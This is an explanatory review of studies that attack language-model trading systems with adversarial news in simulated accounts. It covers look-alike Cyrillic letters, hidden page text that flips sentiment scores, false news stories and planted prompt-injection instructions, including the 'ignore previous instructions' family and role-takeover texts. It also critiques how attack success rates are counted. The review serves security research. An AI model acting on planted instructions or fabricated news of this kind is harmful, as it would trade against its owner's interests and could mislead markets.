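# Adversarial news headlines and trading systems run by language models

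## How does a headline become an order?

Algorithmic trading is the buying and selling of securities by computer program. Such programs have long used news as well as prices, and some now pass the news to a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can classify a passage or answer questions about it. An adversarial headline is one that somebody writes or alters to change how such a system trades. False reports could move markets before trading systems used language models. In 2013, a fake tweet from the Associated Press's hijacked account briefly lowered American share prices. The known experiments on language-model systems all replayed historical data or used simulated accounts, so a "changed order" in their results is a simulated order.

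A ticker is the short code under which a stock trades, such as AAPL for Apple. Someone who owns a stock has a long position and gains when the price rises. Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply, so a short position gains when the price falls. At each step a trading system decides to buy, sell or hold, where hold usually means doing nothing. An order is the resulting instruction to a broker, for instance to buy 50 shares, and a fill is the completed trade at whatever price was available. A backtest runs a strategy on past prices to measure what it would have earned.

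### Two designs

In a sentiment pipeline the language model has one narrow job. It scores headlines as good or bad for a stock, and a fixed rule does the rest. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, built a pipeline of this kind in order to attack it, because they knew of no open-source system that combined a price model with a language model. Theirs trades ten large American stocks, each at most once a day. A language model names the company that a headline is about, and then FinBERT, a model specialised in financial text, gives the headline a score between −1 and 1. The pipeline averages the day's scores for each stock and averages again over seven days to smooth them. Separately, a neural network takes the last 50 days of prices and trading volumes and forecasts the next day's price. The two signals meet in a weighted sum:

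$$\Sigma = w_p\,\Delta + w_n\,\bar{s}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the forecast price change as a fraction of today's price, $\bar{s}$ is the seven-day sentiment, and the weights $w_p$ and $w_n$ add up to 1. The system goes long if $\Sigma$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, goes short if $\Sigma$ falls below $-\tau$, and otherwise stays in cash.

A trading agent leaves the decision to a language model. The agent in Wang and Saxena's *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) is about 130 lines of code around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. Each trading day, the agent receives a market snapshot (prices, volume and indicators computed from them), a summary of the current position, the money available, a setting for how aggressively to trade, and the news as free text. It returns a decision to buy, sell or hold; the number of shares; a take-profit price, at which to close the trade with a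 gain; and a stop-loss price, at which to sell automatically and cap a loss.

Amateurs also build these trading systems. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* describes a software engineer in Pennsylvania who spent two and a half weeks teaching Anthropic's Claude model how he thinks about risk, then let it trade $100,000 in a simulated brokerage account.

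*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents that choose which tools to call as they go from agents that follow a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and execution. Larger systems split the work among several models. In the general scheme in *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026), analysts read the evidence, a coordinator combines their assessments, a controller checks the result against risk limits, and an executor submits the order.

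In a pipeline, an attacker's headline can change only one number in a weighted sum, and the weight is fixed in advance. In a trading agent, the headline is in the same prompt as the prices and the trading policy, and no formula limits how much one sentence can affect the agent's decision.

### Three kinds of attack text

Suppose an invented company, Halden Tools, raises its profit forecast, and a news site reports it under the headline "Halden Tools raises profit forecast".

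An invisible edit changes what software reads without changing how that headline looks to a person. Somebody could replace the capital H in "Halden" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, and a program searching for the company's name might miss it. The other kind of invisible edit hides text in the page's code, such as a remark about the weather, which the browser never displays but a poorly written scraper collects along with the headline.

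False news is an invented or distorted report in ordinary language, such as a story that Halden Tools has won a regional design award that does not exist. It contains no instruction to the model. Wang and Saxena call its use "information injection".

A planted instruction, by contrast, is addressed directly to the model. A harmless example would be a request at the foot of an article for any software that summarises the page to answer in rhyme. Planting such instructions is usually called prompt injection.

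The categories overlap somewhat. Hidden text can carry either a false statement or an instruction, and in Rizvani and colleagues' experiments it was a statement of bad news. Wang and Saxena count five groups of text as information injection, but one of them gives the agent a few selected indicators and directs it to decide on those alone, which is at least partly an instruction.

### From publication to profit or loss

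Most attackers in this literature must act at the publication stage. The weakest, described by Wang and Saxena, has only a public account on a platform such as X. This attacker cannot change the genuine Halden headline but can post a false one next to it. Altering the genuine headline requires more access. Rizvani and colleagues have in mind a dishonest writer at the source or someone who intercepts the text on its way to the trading system, and they consider tampering inside a commercial news vendor very unlikely.

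The system then has to collect the item. It may buy a feed from a vendor, scrape web pages, or search a store of articles and keep only the top few. At this stage an attacker can try to get false items in by posting many of them or by making them striking enough to rank well. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures this stage separately with an exposure rate, the share of retrieved items that are false. Most other tests begin after collection. Wang and Saxena put the false item straight into the agent's news text. Sua and colleagues assume that the attacker's posts get in and vary the share of the analyst's reading that those posts make up. Success rates from tests like these apply to an item that has already arrived, and counting the posts that never get that far can only lower them.

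The pipeline must next match "Halden Tools" to the right ticker. An attacker can use look-alike letters to make this match fail, in which case the good news drops out of the day's average. The pipeline then interprets the headline, and at this step hidden text or false news can turn a good score into a bad one.

How much that matters depends on how the system combines the score with everything else. Take Rizvani and colleagues' formula with invented numbers. The Halden headline scores 0.8 and a second headline that day scores 0.2, so the daily mean is 0.5. The previous six days averaged 0.1 each, which makes the seven-day sentiment (0.5 + 0.6) / 7, or about 0.157. The price model forecasts a rise of 1%. With weights of 0.9 on price and 0.1 on news, the sum is

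$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.157 \approx 0.0247$$

and with a threshold of 0.02 the system buys. Now let hidden text drag the Halden score down to −0.9. The daily mean falls to −0.35, the seven-day sentiment to about 0.036, the sum to about 0.0126, and the purchase disappears. If look-alike letters merely remove the headline, the sum comes to about 0.0204 and the system still buys, just barely. So the same edit can decide the trade on one day and do nothing on another, depending on how close the sum already was to the threshold. The smoothing also cuts both ways, since it dilutes a bad score but keeps it in the average for a week.

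A trading agent run by a language model has no explicit formula for turning a headline into an order that someone could inspect. The model weighs the false item against the indicators in its prompt or, in a multi-agent system, a coordinator weighs it against the other analysts' reports. An attacker who can only write text might publish the same claim from several accounts, so that independent sources appear to agree. The attacker might also target the decision directly by planting instructions for the model to ignore its trading policy.

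Software turns the model's output into an order and sends it through a broker's programming interface. A risk check may shrink or refuse the order on the way. Someone who only publishes headlines cannot directly control this part of the system. Yan and colleagues also consider attackers with inside access, who could work without a headline by falsifying the stored record of what the account owns or the reports of completed trades sent back to the agent.

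The last steps are the fill and the result. In the backtests of both Rizvani and colleagues and Wang and Saxena, orders fill at the next market opening. In live trading, that delay would give the company some hours to deny a false story, but an agent that trades within seconds would leave no time for a denial. After the fill, the account gains or loses depending on the stock's price, and a few false sentences that triggered an order from one small account will not necessarily move that price.

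### What counts as a successful attack

Most of these studies report an attack success rate, the share of attacked decisions that count as changed. To compute it, researchers run the system twice on the same day's data, once with the attack and once without, and compare the two decisions, but they disagree on which differences to count.

Wang and Saxena count any change from the clean decision, and so do Liu and colleagues. Over $N$ decisions,

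$$\text{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{\#\{i : d_i^{\text{attack}} \neq d_i^{\text{clean}}\}}{N}$$

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, set a stricter test. The attacker has a target $t$, either buy or sell, and a day enters the count only if the clean decision differed from that target:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{target}} = \frac{\#\{i : d_i^{\text{clean}} \neq t,\ d_i^{\text{attack}} = t\}}{\#\{i : d_i^{\text{clean}} \neq t\}}$$

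An invented example shows how much these can differ. An attacker wants a system to sell and attacks it on 100 days. In the table below, the rows show the system's decisions without the attack and the columns show its decisions under attack.

| Clean decision | Days | Buy under attack | Hold under attack | Sell under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 30 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| Hold | 50 | 4 | 30 | 16 |
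| Sell | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The attack changed the decision on 20 of the buy days, 20 of the hold days and 10 of the sell days. If any change counts as a success, the attack success rate is 50 out of 100, or 50%. The targeted rate excludes the 20 days on which the system would have sold anyway. The attack produced a sale on 8 + 16 = 24 of the remaining 80 days, or 30%.

The targeted count can also be the higher of the two. Suppose another system would have sold on 90 of its 100 days, and an attack turns 6 of the other 10 into sales and changes nothing else. Counting any change gives 6% (6 of 100 days), while the targeted count gives 60% (6 of the 10 days that were not already sales). The first system looks far more vulnerable than this one if any change counts, but half as vulnerable by the targeted count, even though the decisions are the same under both counts. A rate from one paper therefore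 cannot be ranked against a rate from another unless both counted the same way.

Small denominators make success rates even harder to compare. Na and colleagues report an attack that succeeded 100% of the time on Microsoft stock, but they note that the figure is based on three days. Success counts also differ in whether they include cancelled purchases. In one set of Wang and Saxena's tests, 60 of the 543 successes were planned purchases that bad news turned into holds. The any-change count includes all 60, but a targeted count with "sell" as the target would include none.

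Counting any change has a further weakness. Language models can answer the same question differently on different runs, so a random change would count as a successful attack. Wang and Saxena checked for this by rerunning their agent 150 times with no attack text, and the decision never changed, so their rates are probably not inflated in this way. When Na and colleagues repeated part of their experiments, the success rates moved by about four percentage points on average between runs, so a gap of that size between two of their results is weak evidence of a real difference.

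### Decisions, orders and losses

Even an accurate success rate doesn't measure an attack's financial effect. Suppose false news changes a hold on Halden Tools to a sell, but the account owns no Halden shares and its rules forbid short selling. The changed decision then produces no order. Na and colleagues found that similar cases were common when they substituted single attacked decisions into a backtest of a $100,000 account that could only hold long positions. For four of the five attacks, the median successful change in a decision altered the account's final value by $0, because the position stayed the same.

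An order can also go through and do no harm. If the false story makes the system sell Halden the day before the whole market drops, the victim ends up better off. Rizvani and colleagues therefore log three things for each attacked day: whether the model misread the headline, whether the action changed, and how much the return over the whole test period differed from the clean run's.

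## Can edits that people cannot see change what the system trades?

Edits that people cannot see can change what the system trades, at least in a simulated account. Rizvani and colleagues altered headlines in ways that a human reader would not notice, and their sentiment pipeline either failed to identify which company the news was about or misclassified good news as bad, which led to different trades. It is less clear how often this happened, because the paper does not consistently define its most striking figure, a changed decision on 100% of attacked days.

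### One stock, one day

The attacker in these experiments wants the pipeline's owner to earn less money. The attacker knows that the system reads headlines, matches them to stocks and scores them, and also knows one stock that it trades, perhaps from watching earlier trades, but doesn't know the rest of the portfolio or the details of the models. The attacker cannot change prices, retrain a model or edit the body of an article, and every edit must be invisible to people. The attacker acts on only one day to stay unnoticed.

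The pipeline traded Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Eli Lilly, Exxon Mobil, JPMorgan Chase, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. Its headlines came from Refinitiv, a commercial vendor of financial news and data. Rizvani and colleagues trained its price forecaster, an LSTM (long short-term memory network, a neural network designed for sequences), on prices from 2013 to 2023. They ran the whole system with a simulated $1 million from February 2024 to April 2025. The simulation included commissions and executed trades at slightly worse prices than expected.

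Suppose a stock has $N_t$ headlines on day $t$, and the $j$-th of them scores $s_t^{(j)}$. The daily mean and the seven-day average are then:

$$s_t = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{j=1}^{N_t} s_t^{(j)}, \qquad \bar{s}_t = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k=0}^{6} s_{t-k}$$

The seven-day figure has weight $w_n$ in the weighted sum from the previous section, which the system compares with the thresholds $\tau$ and $-\tau$. Rizvani and colleagues tuned the weights, the threshold and the share of capital per trade on the training data and then kept them fixed. They do not report the resulting values.

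Without any attack, this pipeline earned 19.22% over the test period, while a version that used only the price forecast earned 7.9%. The gap means that the sentiment term changed trades in this system, so corrupting the term could change them too. The test covered only ten stocks over fourteen months, which is too little to prove that headlines add that much return in general.

For each test, the researchers edited all of one stock's headlines on one day, replayed the full 14 months, and compared the result with a replay that had no edits. They repeated this for each day and each stock. They put the total at about 8,000 edits, from 10 stocks, 420 days and two kinds of attack. That is an upper limit, because a day without headlines has nothing to edit. Both replays used the same prices, costs and trading rules, and the researchers fixed the random seeds of the models they ran themselves, including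 FinBERT, so any difference between the two replays should come from the edit.

### Look-alike letters lose the news

A computer stores each letter as a number. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same in most fonts but have different numbers, and a language model works from the numbers. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A letter from another alphabet in the middle of a familiar name can turn the name into an "unknown" token or a string of meaningless fragments.

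This weakness was publicly known well before anyone tried it on a trading system. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) put a single Cyrillic letter into the word "paypal", and Google Translate rendered it in Russian as the word for "father". They used similar tricks against software for translation, sentiment analysis and name recognition, and found every system they tested vulnerable to at least three of their four variants. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) used an algorithm to choose which characters to alter in order to mislead a fact-checking system, and the algorithm often selected names and main verbs. A company's name is also an obvious weak point in a trading pipeline, because the pipeline needs it to match a headline to a stock.

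Rizvani and colleagues replaced letters in the company's name and left the rest of the headline alone. The matching step has to assign each headline to one of the ten tickers or label it "unrecognized". After the edit, it failed on 5,957 of 6,012 headlines (99.1%).

Some of those failures would have happened without the attack. The pipeline matched only about 90% of the headlines correctly before the attack, and the edit reduced that to 0.9%, a drop of about 89 percentage points. The 90% seems to conflict with the paper's statement that the researchers checked about 7,000 matches by hand and found no mistakes. A plausible explanation is that the "errors" in the clean run may largely be headlines that the vendor filed under one company but that are about another. For example, a search for Microsoft in Refinitiv's database can return a headline about Nvidia if the article mentions Microsoft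 further down. The right answer is then "unrecognized" or "Nvidia", even though the vendor filed the story under Microsoft.

It is also unclear which model failed at the matching step. Rizvani and colleagues list the failures under FinBERT, but the version of FinBERT named in their appendix is a classifier. Araci (2019) built it by training BERT, an older general language model, on financial text. According to Prosus, the internet company that publishes the model, it outputs probabilities for the labels positive, negative and neutral. A model like that cannot answer a written request to pick one of ten tickers, which is how Rizvani and colleagues set up the matching step. Presumably some other model or an added component did this job in the FinBERT system. If so, the 99.1% measures that component's weakness, and an owner who wanted to fix the problem would have to start there.

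After the edit, the pipeline still scores a headline's sentiment more or less correctly but no longer counts the headline towards any stock. In a trial on nine Nvidia headlines from 1 August 2024, it recognised eight as Nvidia news before the edit and none after it. Six of the nine sentiment scores changed by less than 0.03, and the largest change was 0.22.

Look-alike letters are therefore an imprecise way to attack, because they delete the news whether it was good or bad. An attacker who wants to block a purchase has to wait for good news. If the day's headlines about Nvidia were gloomy, deleting them would make the pipeline's assessment of the stock more positive and might even keep its owner from making a bad sale.

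### Hidden text reverses the score

The other edit lets the attacker control the direction. Rizvani and colleagues added the same short phrase about losses and job cuts to every attacked headline, in page code that browsers do not display.

FinBERT's score changed sign on 65.6% of the headlines. This figure leaves out headlines whose scores were already negative and fell further. The average change in score was −1.03, on a scale from −1 to 1. Very little text is needed to do this, which is perhaps unsurprising for a model that scores one short passage at a time and cannot check whether the last few words belong there. Visible wording can mislead such models too. *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 93.4% for fluent text against financial models such as FinBERT.

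Rizvani and colleagues explicitly assume that nothing cleans the text before it reaches the model, and both invisible edits depend on this. Software that keeps only what a browser would display removes the hidden phrase, and a small program that the researchers wrote turned their look-alike letters back into Latin ones every time. They defend the assumption by arguing that perfect cleaning is hard, and they tested common scraping libraries and surveyed practitioners to see whether it was realistic. Because of this assumption, the 99.1% and 65.6% in this section are failure rates for unprotected pipelines.

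### Nine headlines about Nvidia

The same nine Nvidia headlines show how a misread headline works its way towards an order. These are FinBERT's scores with and without the hidden phrase:

| Headline | Clean score | Score with hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.901 | −0.916 |
| 2 | 0.832 | −0.939 |
| 3 | 0.832 | −0.939 |
| 4 | 0.854 | −0.883 |
| 5 | 0.713 | −0.936 |
| 6 | 0.908 | −0.558 |
| 7 | 0.035 | −0.945 |
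| 8 | −0.290 | −0.961 |
| 9 | −0.290 | −0.961 |
| **Mean** | **0.499** | **−0.893** |

Seven scores went from positive to negative, and the two that were already negative fell further. The day's mean dropped by 1.39. But the pipeline averages over seven days, so the figure that enters the sum dropped by only a seventh of that:

$$\frac{-0.893 - 0.499}{7} \approx -0.199$$

(The matching step had failed to recognise headline 6 as Nvidia news even before the attack, so the pipeline may really have averaged eight scores. The drop is still about 0.20.)

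Rizvani and colleagues describe Nvidia's sentiment that day as moving from positive to strongly negative. That is true of the daily mean, but the seven-day average turns negative only if it started below about 0.20. After a good week for Nvidia, it would stay positive.

Whether the trade changes depends on the weight $w_n$ and the threshold $\tau$. The hidden text lowers the sum by $0.199\,w_n$. This cancels a purchase if the clean sum was above $\tau$ by no more than that amount, and turns a cash position into a short sale if the clean sum was above $-\tau$ by less than that amount. Turning a purchase directly into a short sale requires $0.199\,w_n > 2\tau$, because the sum has to fall from above $\tau$ to below $-\tau$.

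The real weights and threshold are not in the paper, so this example uses the invented ones from the previous section: weights of 0.9 on price and 0.1 on news, and a threshold of 0.02. With these values, the hidden text lowers the sum by 0.0199. The next table combines the real Nvidia scores with three invented sets of surrounding conditions.

| Mean score of the other six days | Price forecast | Clean sum | Clean decision | Sum under attack | Decision under attack |
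|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | +0.5% | 0.0288 | Long | 0.0089 | Cash |
| 0.40 | +1.0% | 0.0504 | Long | 0.0305 | Long |
| 0.00 | −1.0% | −0.0019 | Cash | −0.0218 | Short |

The same nine edits cancel a purchase in the first row, do nothing in the second, and trigger a short sale in the third. With these weights, they could never turn a purchase into a short sale, because the shift they cause is too small to cross the 0.04 gap between the two thresholds. If news had a weight of 0.3 and the thresholds stayed the same, the shift would be about 0.06 and some purchases would become short sales. The more weight an owner gives the news, the larger the shift an attacker can cause.

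The seven-day average can also delay the effect. If the sum is safely above the threshold on 1 August but close to it on 5 August, the false bad news could cancel a purchase four days after the attacker stopped.

Look-alike letters have a weaker effect on this day. They remove all eight recognised headlines, whose mean was 0.448, so the effect depends on how the pipeline scores a day with no news. The formula for the daily mean would divide by zero, and Rizvani and colleagues do not explain what their system does instead. If the system records a neutral 0, the seven-day average falls by 0.064, about a third of the drop from hidden text. With the invented weights, that lowers the sum by 0.0064, which changes none of the three decisions in the table. If the system skips the day and averages the other six, the average could rise or fall, or stay the same if those six days had the same mean as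 the deleted one.

This arithmetic also assumes that the attacker edits every Nvidia headline that day. Rizvani and colleagues did so throughout, though they conclude that changing just one headline on a random day can cause a substantial loss. The difference doesn't matter on days with only one headline, and there must have been many of those, since 6,012 headlines over ten stocks and 420 days come to about 1.4 per stock per day. But on this day, with nine headlines, an attacker who could alter only headline 1, such as a dishonest writer at one outlet, would lower the daily mean by 0.20 and the seven-day average by 0.03, and again none of the three decisions would change. Editing all nine would take someone who can intercept the whole feed, a considerably stronger attacker than "outsider" implies.

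### How often did the decision change?

Rizvani and colleagues report that look-alike letters changed the decision on 100% of attacked days. This is hard to reconcile with the averaging just described, and the paper supports two interpretations of the result.

Their description of the method defines a change as a different action on the attacked stock on the attacked day. By that definition, 100% would mean that deleting a single day's headlines pushed the sum across a threshold for every stock on every day with news. But the deletion moves the seven-day average only a little, and it should hardly move it at all on days when the news was roughly neutral. The sum would have had to be very close to a threshold almost all the time. The attack also could not have affected the 55 headlines that the pipeline still matched or the roughly 10% that it had not matched before the attack. If one of these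 was the only headline that day, the edit did not change the sum.

In the paper's summary, the result is instead that every attacked day produced "at least one action flip". This could mean a change in any of the ten stocks at any point in the rest of the replay, which is a much easier standard to meet. The missing score affects seven days of decisions on the attacked stock, and later changes come through the cash balance. If the pipeline skips one purchase, it has more cash the next day, can afford a different order in another stock, and may never return to the path of the clean run.

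The same research group had already seen this happen without any news. *SAMLAF* (Apruzzese and Rizvani, 2026) summarises the group's tests on a pipeline that traded 38 stocks on price forecasts alone. The group made a tiny change to one stock's price data on one day out of 666. The forecast hardly moved, but in the worked example the system made one different trade, which affected all its later decisions. If a price error that small can affect every later decision, then "at least one flip somewhere" is a poor measure of how badly the pipeline misread the news.

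The appendix lists software versions, prompts and letter substitutions but gives no counting rule, so it does not settle which reading is right. The paper's results for nine other language models add to the doubt. For each one, the share of "days impacted" by look-alike letters equals, to one decimal place, the drop in the share of headlines matched correctly. The first is supposed to be a percentage of days and the second is a percentage of headlines, so they would be very unlikely to match nine times by chance. The column for those models most likely records lost matches, not changed trades. FinBERT's figure by the same method would be 89.1%, so its 100% must come from some other count or from a mistake.

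Another possible explanation for the higher rate of the weaker edit is that the pipeline makes no decision on a stock with no recognised news, and the researchers counted "no decision" as different from "hold". Every day on which the attack removed all the headlines would then count as changed, even if the account held the same shares afterwards. Nothing in the paper confirms this.

Rizvani and colleagues do not directly count the decisions that hidden text changed. They report that 77.3% of the runs ended with a lower return than the clean run, and a later table lists the same figure under "days impacted". The attack must have changed an order in at least 77.3% of runs, because with identical prices and costs, the final return can differ only if at least one order differed in timing, size or direction. Runs that ended with a higher return would add to that share. But this figure too counts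 changes anywhere in the 14 months, so it is not comparable to the attack success rates in other studies, which compare two decisions made on the same day.

The paper compares attacked runs only with untouched ones, so neither figure shows how much the attack itself contributed. The researchers could have run a control by deleting one neutral headline at random, or changing one day's score by 0.01, and counting how many replays went differently. If these harmless changes also altered most runs, the high rates would mainly reflect how unstable the simulated account was. If they altered few, there would be much stronger evidence that the invisible edits themselves changed the trades.

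## Does false news work better than planted instructions?

Wang and Saxena found that false news worked much better than planted instructions on a single trading agent, changing 61.7% of its decisions compared with 13.8%. When Na and colleagues tried both on a team of models, the instructions worked slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. All the trades were simulated. The two groups wrote very different instructions and gave them to models with different jobs, so the results are less contradictory than they look.

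### One agent on one trading day

The attacker in Wang and Saxena's study can only post in public, has no money to trade with, and doesn't know which model the agent runs or what its prompt contains.

The agent's prompt describes a disciplined trend follower. The agent should lean towards buying when a stock's price is above both its 20-day and 50-day moving averages (averages of past prices that give the latest days the most weight), and towards selling or reducing its position when the price is below both. It can own only one stock at a time.

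For the main test, the researchers ran this agent on 15 American stocks on a single trading day. Without an attack, it would have bought five of them (Exxon Mobil, Devon Energy, Lumentum, Micron and SanDisk) and held the other ten. The researchers wrote five texts for each of five kinds of false news and ran every text ten times on every stock, for a total of 3,750 runs. They tested four kinds of planted instruction in the same way, for another 3,000 runs. An attack counted as a success even if it changed only the number of shares.

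| Kind of false news | What the text contains | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Single invented fact | One concrete event reported as breaking news, such as an executive's arrest | 79.1% |
| Fake indicator readings | Invented values for the technical indicators that the agent also receives from real prices | 64.8% |
| Staged agreement | The same conclusion attributed to several sources | 61.6% |
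| Selected evidence | A few one-sided points, with a direction to decide on those alone | 52.5% |
| Vague sentiment | A claim that opinion has turned, with no event behind it | 50.7% |
| **All false news** | | **61.7%** |

The planted instructions worked best when they were written to take over the agent's role or claim authority over it (22.8%). Those written to replace its instructions (16.9%), get around its policy limits (8.9%) or make it misuse its tools (6.7%) did worse. This agent has no tools, so the texts about tools could not work as designed. Excluding those texts raises the average for instructions to 16.2% and reduces false news's lead from a factor of 4.5 to 3.8. Wang and Saxena treat the smaller factor as the conservative figure.

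Very few of the successful attacks had trivial effects. In 95.1% of the 2,730 runs where the decision changed, the system switched between buying, selling and holding. In the rest, only the size of the order changed, by at least 67 shares.

If "selected evidence", which is partly an instruction, is counted as one and the texts about tools are left out, false news still has a higher average success rate, at about 64% compared with 25% for instructions. In the sample texts that Wang and Saxena print, the other kinds of false news also guide the agent by ending with a view on how to trade the stock or how attractive it looks. The exception is the single invented fact, which leaves that conclusion to the agent and still had the highest success rate.

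### How far to trust the gap

The number of runs makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Repeating the same text ten times on the same stock, with the model's randomness set low, will mostly give the same answer. Lumentum, Micron and SanDisk each have a false-news rate of exactly 40.0%, as would happen if 10 of the 25 texts worked every time and the other 15 never did.

Comparing the results stock by stock is more informative. False news beat planted instructions on all 15 stocks, and the narrowest lead, on the cloud company Nebius, was 28 percentage points (81.2% against 53.5%). The 15 results are not fully independent, because they come from one day and the same market conditions affected every stock, but a result this consistent is unlikely to be luck.

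A more serious limit is that the comparison between false news and planted instructions rests on a single date. Wang and Saxena ran a second set of false stories, built around particular types of event, on the next trading day. These changed 543 of 990 decisions (55%), so false news worked on more than one day, but they did not repeat the planted instructions.

The researchers also did not add a harmless paragraph to the prompt to see whether any extra text would change the decision, a gap they acknowledge. Their 150 unchanged reruns without attack text rule out random variation, but not the possibility that any added text would have had an effect.

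The planted instructions can partly stand in for the missing control, because they also add text to the prompt. They changed no decisions on Apple, Lumentum, Micron or SanDisk in 200 runs per stock. Extra text alone therefore can't explain why false news changed 74.4% of decisions on Apple and 40% on each of the other three.

On Amazon and Nebius, however, planted instructions changed more than half of the decisions. Together with Netflix (36%), these stocks account for about two thirds of all the successful instructions in the test. False news also did best on these three stocks, with success rates of 81% to 87%. Perhaps the agent was already so close to trading them that almost any added text could change its decision. If so, some of the false-news successes on these stocks had little to do with the content of the news.

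The way the texts were presented could also have favoured false news. In the main test, the false items appeared under a marker labelling them adversarial, which no real attacker would include. Wang and Saxena call this choice conservative because a model may discount flagged text. In a smaller test of false stories on three stocks, GPT-4o-mini changed its decision in 34% of runs with the marker and in 60% when the same stories appeared as ordinary headlines at the top of the feed.

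That makes 61.7% look like an underestimate for false news. But it doesn't show that the gap is also an underestimate, because the unmarked test covered only false news. A warning marker might well do more to stop a model from obeying an instruction than from believing a false story. If the planted instructions carried the same marker, as the general description of the protocol suggests, some of the 48-point gap may come from the marker. Running the same instructions without it would be an easy way to find out.

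### Why would an agent believe a story and ignore a command?

Wang and Saxena's explanation is that a planted instruction to abandon the trading policy conflicts with the agent's goal, so the model sticks to the policy. False news creates no such conflict, because in their account the policy amounts to "treat news as evidence and act on it". An agent that reads about an invented arrest can therefore follow its policy and still make the wrong trade.

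The breakdown by type fits this reasonably well, since among the instructions that could have worked, those aimed directly at the policy's limits did worst. There is a parallel outside trading. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested agents with state-of-the-art defences against planted instructions. Such instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while forged data succeeded up to 50% of the time. The forgeries were technical details, such as the name of a comment's author, rather than false news, but they too worked without giving the model a command.

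The agent's actual prompt fits the explanation less well, because it contains no general rule to act on news. The prompt has three versions, for aggressive, medium and conservative trading. Only the medium version mentions news, as something that may support a trade when the trend is clear. Wang and Saxena do not state which version they used in the main test. All three versions include the rule to trade in the direction of the trend. Yet a single invented fact changed the decision every time for the five stocks the agent was about to buy. The prices and moving averages had not changed, so the trend rule does not explain the changes in decision.

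More plausibly, the model learned in training that traders sell when a chief executive is arrested, and the written policy was too loose to stop it from acting on this. That would still explain why false news works, but it weakens the claim that the agent was only following its rules. If so, an owner could test a stricter prompt before concluding that the weakness is built in.

Wang and Saxena did not directly test the other half of the explanation, that the trading policy protects the agent from planted instructions. A direct test would give GPT-4o-mini the same instructions with and without the policy. Instead, they compare their 14% success rate with rates of 90% or more that other researchers reported for general-purpose models.

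Planted instructions can be powerful in other settings. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports a test of 11 models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Once the search had returned a single planted document, that document could reliably make nearly any of the models answer "Yes" to any question. But those experiments used different models and differently written instructions, and either difference could explain the contrast. GPT-4o-mini may be better than older models at ignoring commands in the text it reads, with or without a trading policy.

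### A team of models gives a different order

Na and colleagues attacked a system of language models organised like a trading firm. Four analysts report on social media, news, company fundamentals and market prices. A bullish and a bearish researcher then debate the reports, a trader proposes an action, and a risk manager makes the final decision. The senior roles use OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the analysts use the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

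The system made one decision a day on each of five assets (Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla and Bitcoin) over the 61 trading days from January to March 2026, or 305 decisions in all. The researchers chose this period because it came after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised how prices moved.

They tested two attacks that need only web content. In the false-news attack, they replaced 10% of the articles that the news analyst retrieved with invented stories favouring the attacker's target, either buy or sell. In the planted-instruction attack, they left Reddit posts intact and added a block of instructions for the social-media analyst to 10% of them. The rates below use their targeted count, and the numbers of successes follow from their percentages:

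| Target | Days counted | False articles | Planted instructions | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 225 | 49 (21.8%) | 67 (29.8%) | 0.052 |
| Buy | 183 | 35 (19.1%) | 44 (24.0%) | 0.253 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two attacks were equally effective. Neither difference reaches the usual 0.05 threshold, though the one for selling comes close. The test also makes the evidence look a little stronger than it is, because it treats all the days as independent when neighbouring days resemble each other. When the tests on this system were rerun unchanged on a subset of 50 decisions, the results had a standard deviation of 6.9 points. Results on the full sample should vary less, but a lead of five to eight points is still weak evidence that one attack works better than the other.

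The more detailed results favour instructions, but not conclusively. Across the five assets and two targets, instructions did better in six cases, tied in two and did worse in two. Na and colleagues also ran both attacks on simplified teams of three analysts, arranged in four ways. Instructions beat false articles in all eight comparisons on GPT-4.1, but in only four of eight on Alibaba's Qwen3. False news had no lead in these tests close to the 48 points it had in Wang and Saxena's agent.

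### Where the disagreement comes from

The counting rules explain only a small part of the difference. In Wang and Saxena's tests on the second trading day, 474 of the 990 runs (48%) changed to exactly the action that the false story was meant to cause. Na and colleagues' stricter rule would give a somewhat higher figure, because it drops the runs whose clean decision already matched the target. Under that rule, the success rate of false news would fall from 55% to no less than 48%, still more than twice the rate in the team. Wang and Saxena give no such breakdown for planted instructions.

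The design of the system probably matters much more. A single agent reads the false story in the same prompt in which it makes its decision. In the team, one analyst reads the story, and that analyst's report is weighed alongside three others before a debate and a review by a risk manager. When Na and colleagues gave the same inputs to a single GPT-4.1 agent, attacks meant to cause a purchase succeeded 70.2% of the time, compared with 29.1% to 48.1% for their simplified teams. Those figures combine both web-content attacks with a third that tampers with an agent's prompt. Sua and colleagues used false posts that contained no instructions and also found that a single agent's forecasts shifted further than a team's.

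This could account for most of the fall in false news's success rate, from around 60% to around 20%. But a team should dilute planted instructions too. Even under the stricter count, they succeeded more often in the team (24% to 30%) than in the single agent (14%), so something else must have raised their success rate.

The wording of the instructions is the most likely explanation. Wang and Saxena say theirs belong to the "ignore previous instructions" family, which tries to make an agent drop its policy. Na and colleagues wrote theirs for an analyst, telling it which evidence to stress, which claims to distrust and what sort of recommendation to end with. An analyst has no trading policy to abandon, and it can obey these instructions while still writing an analyst's report.

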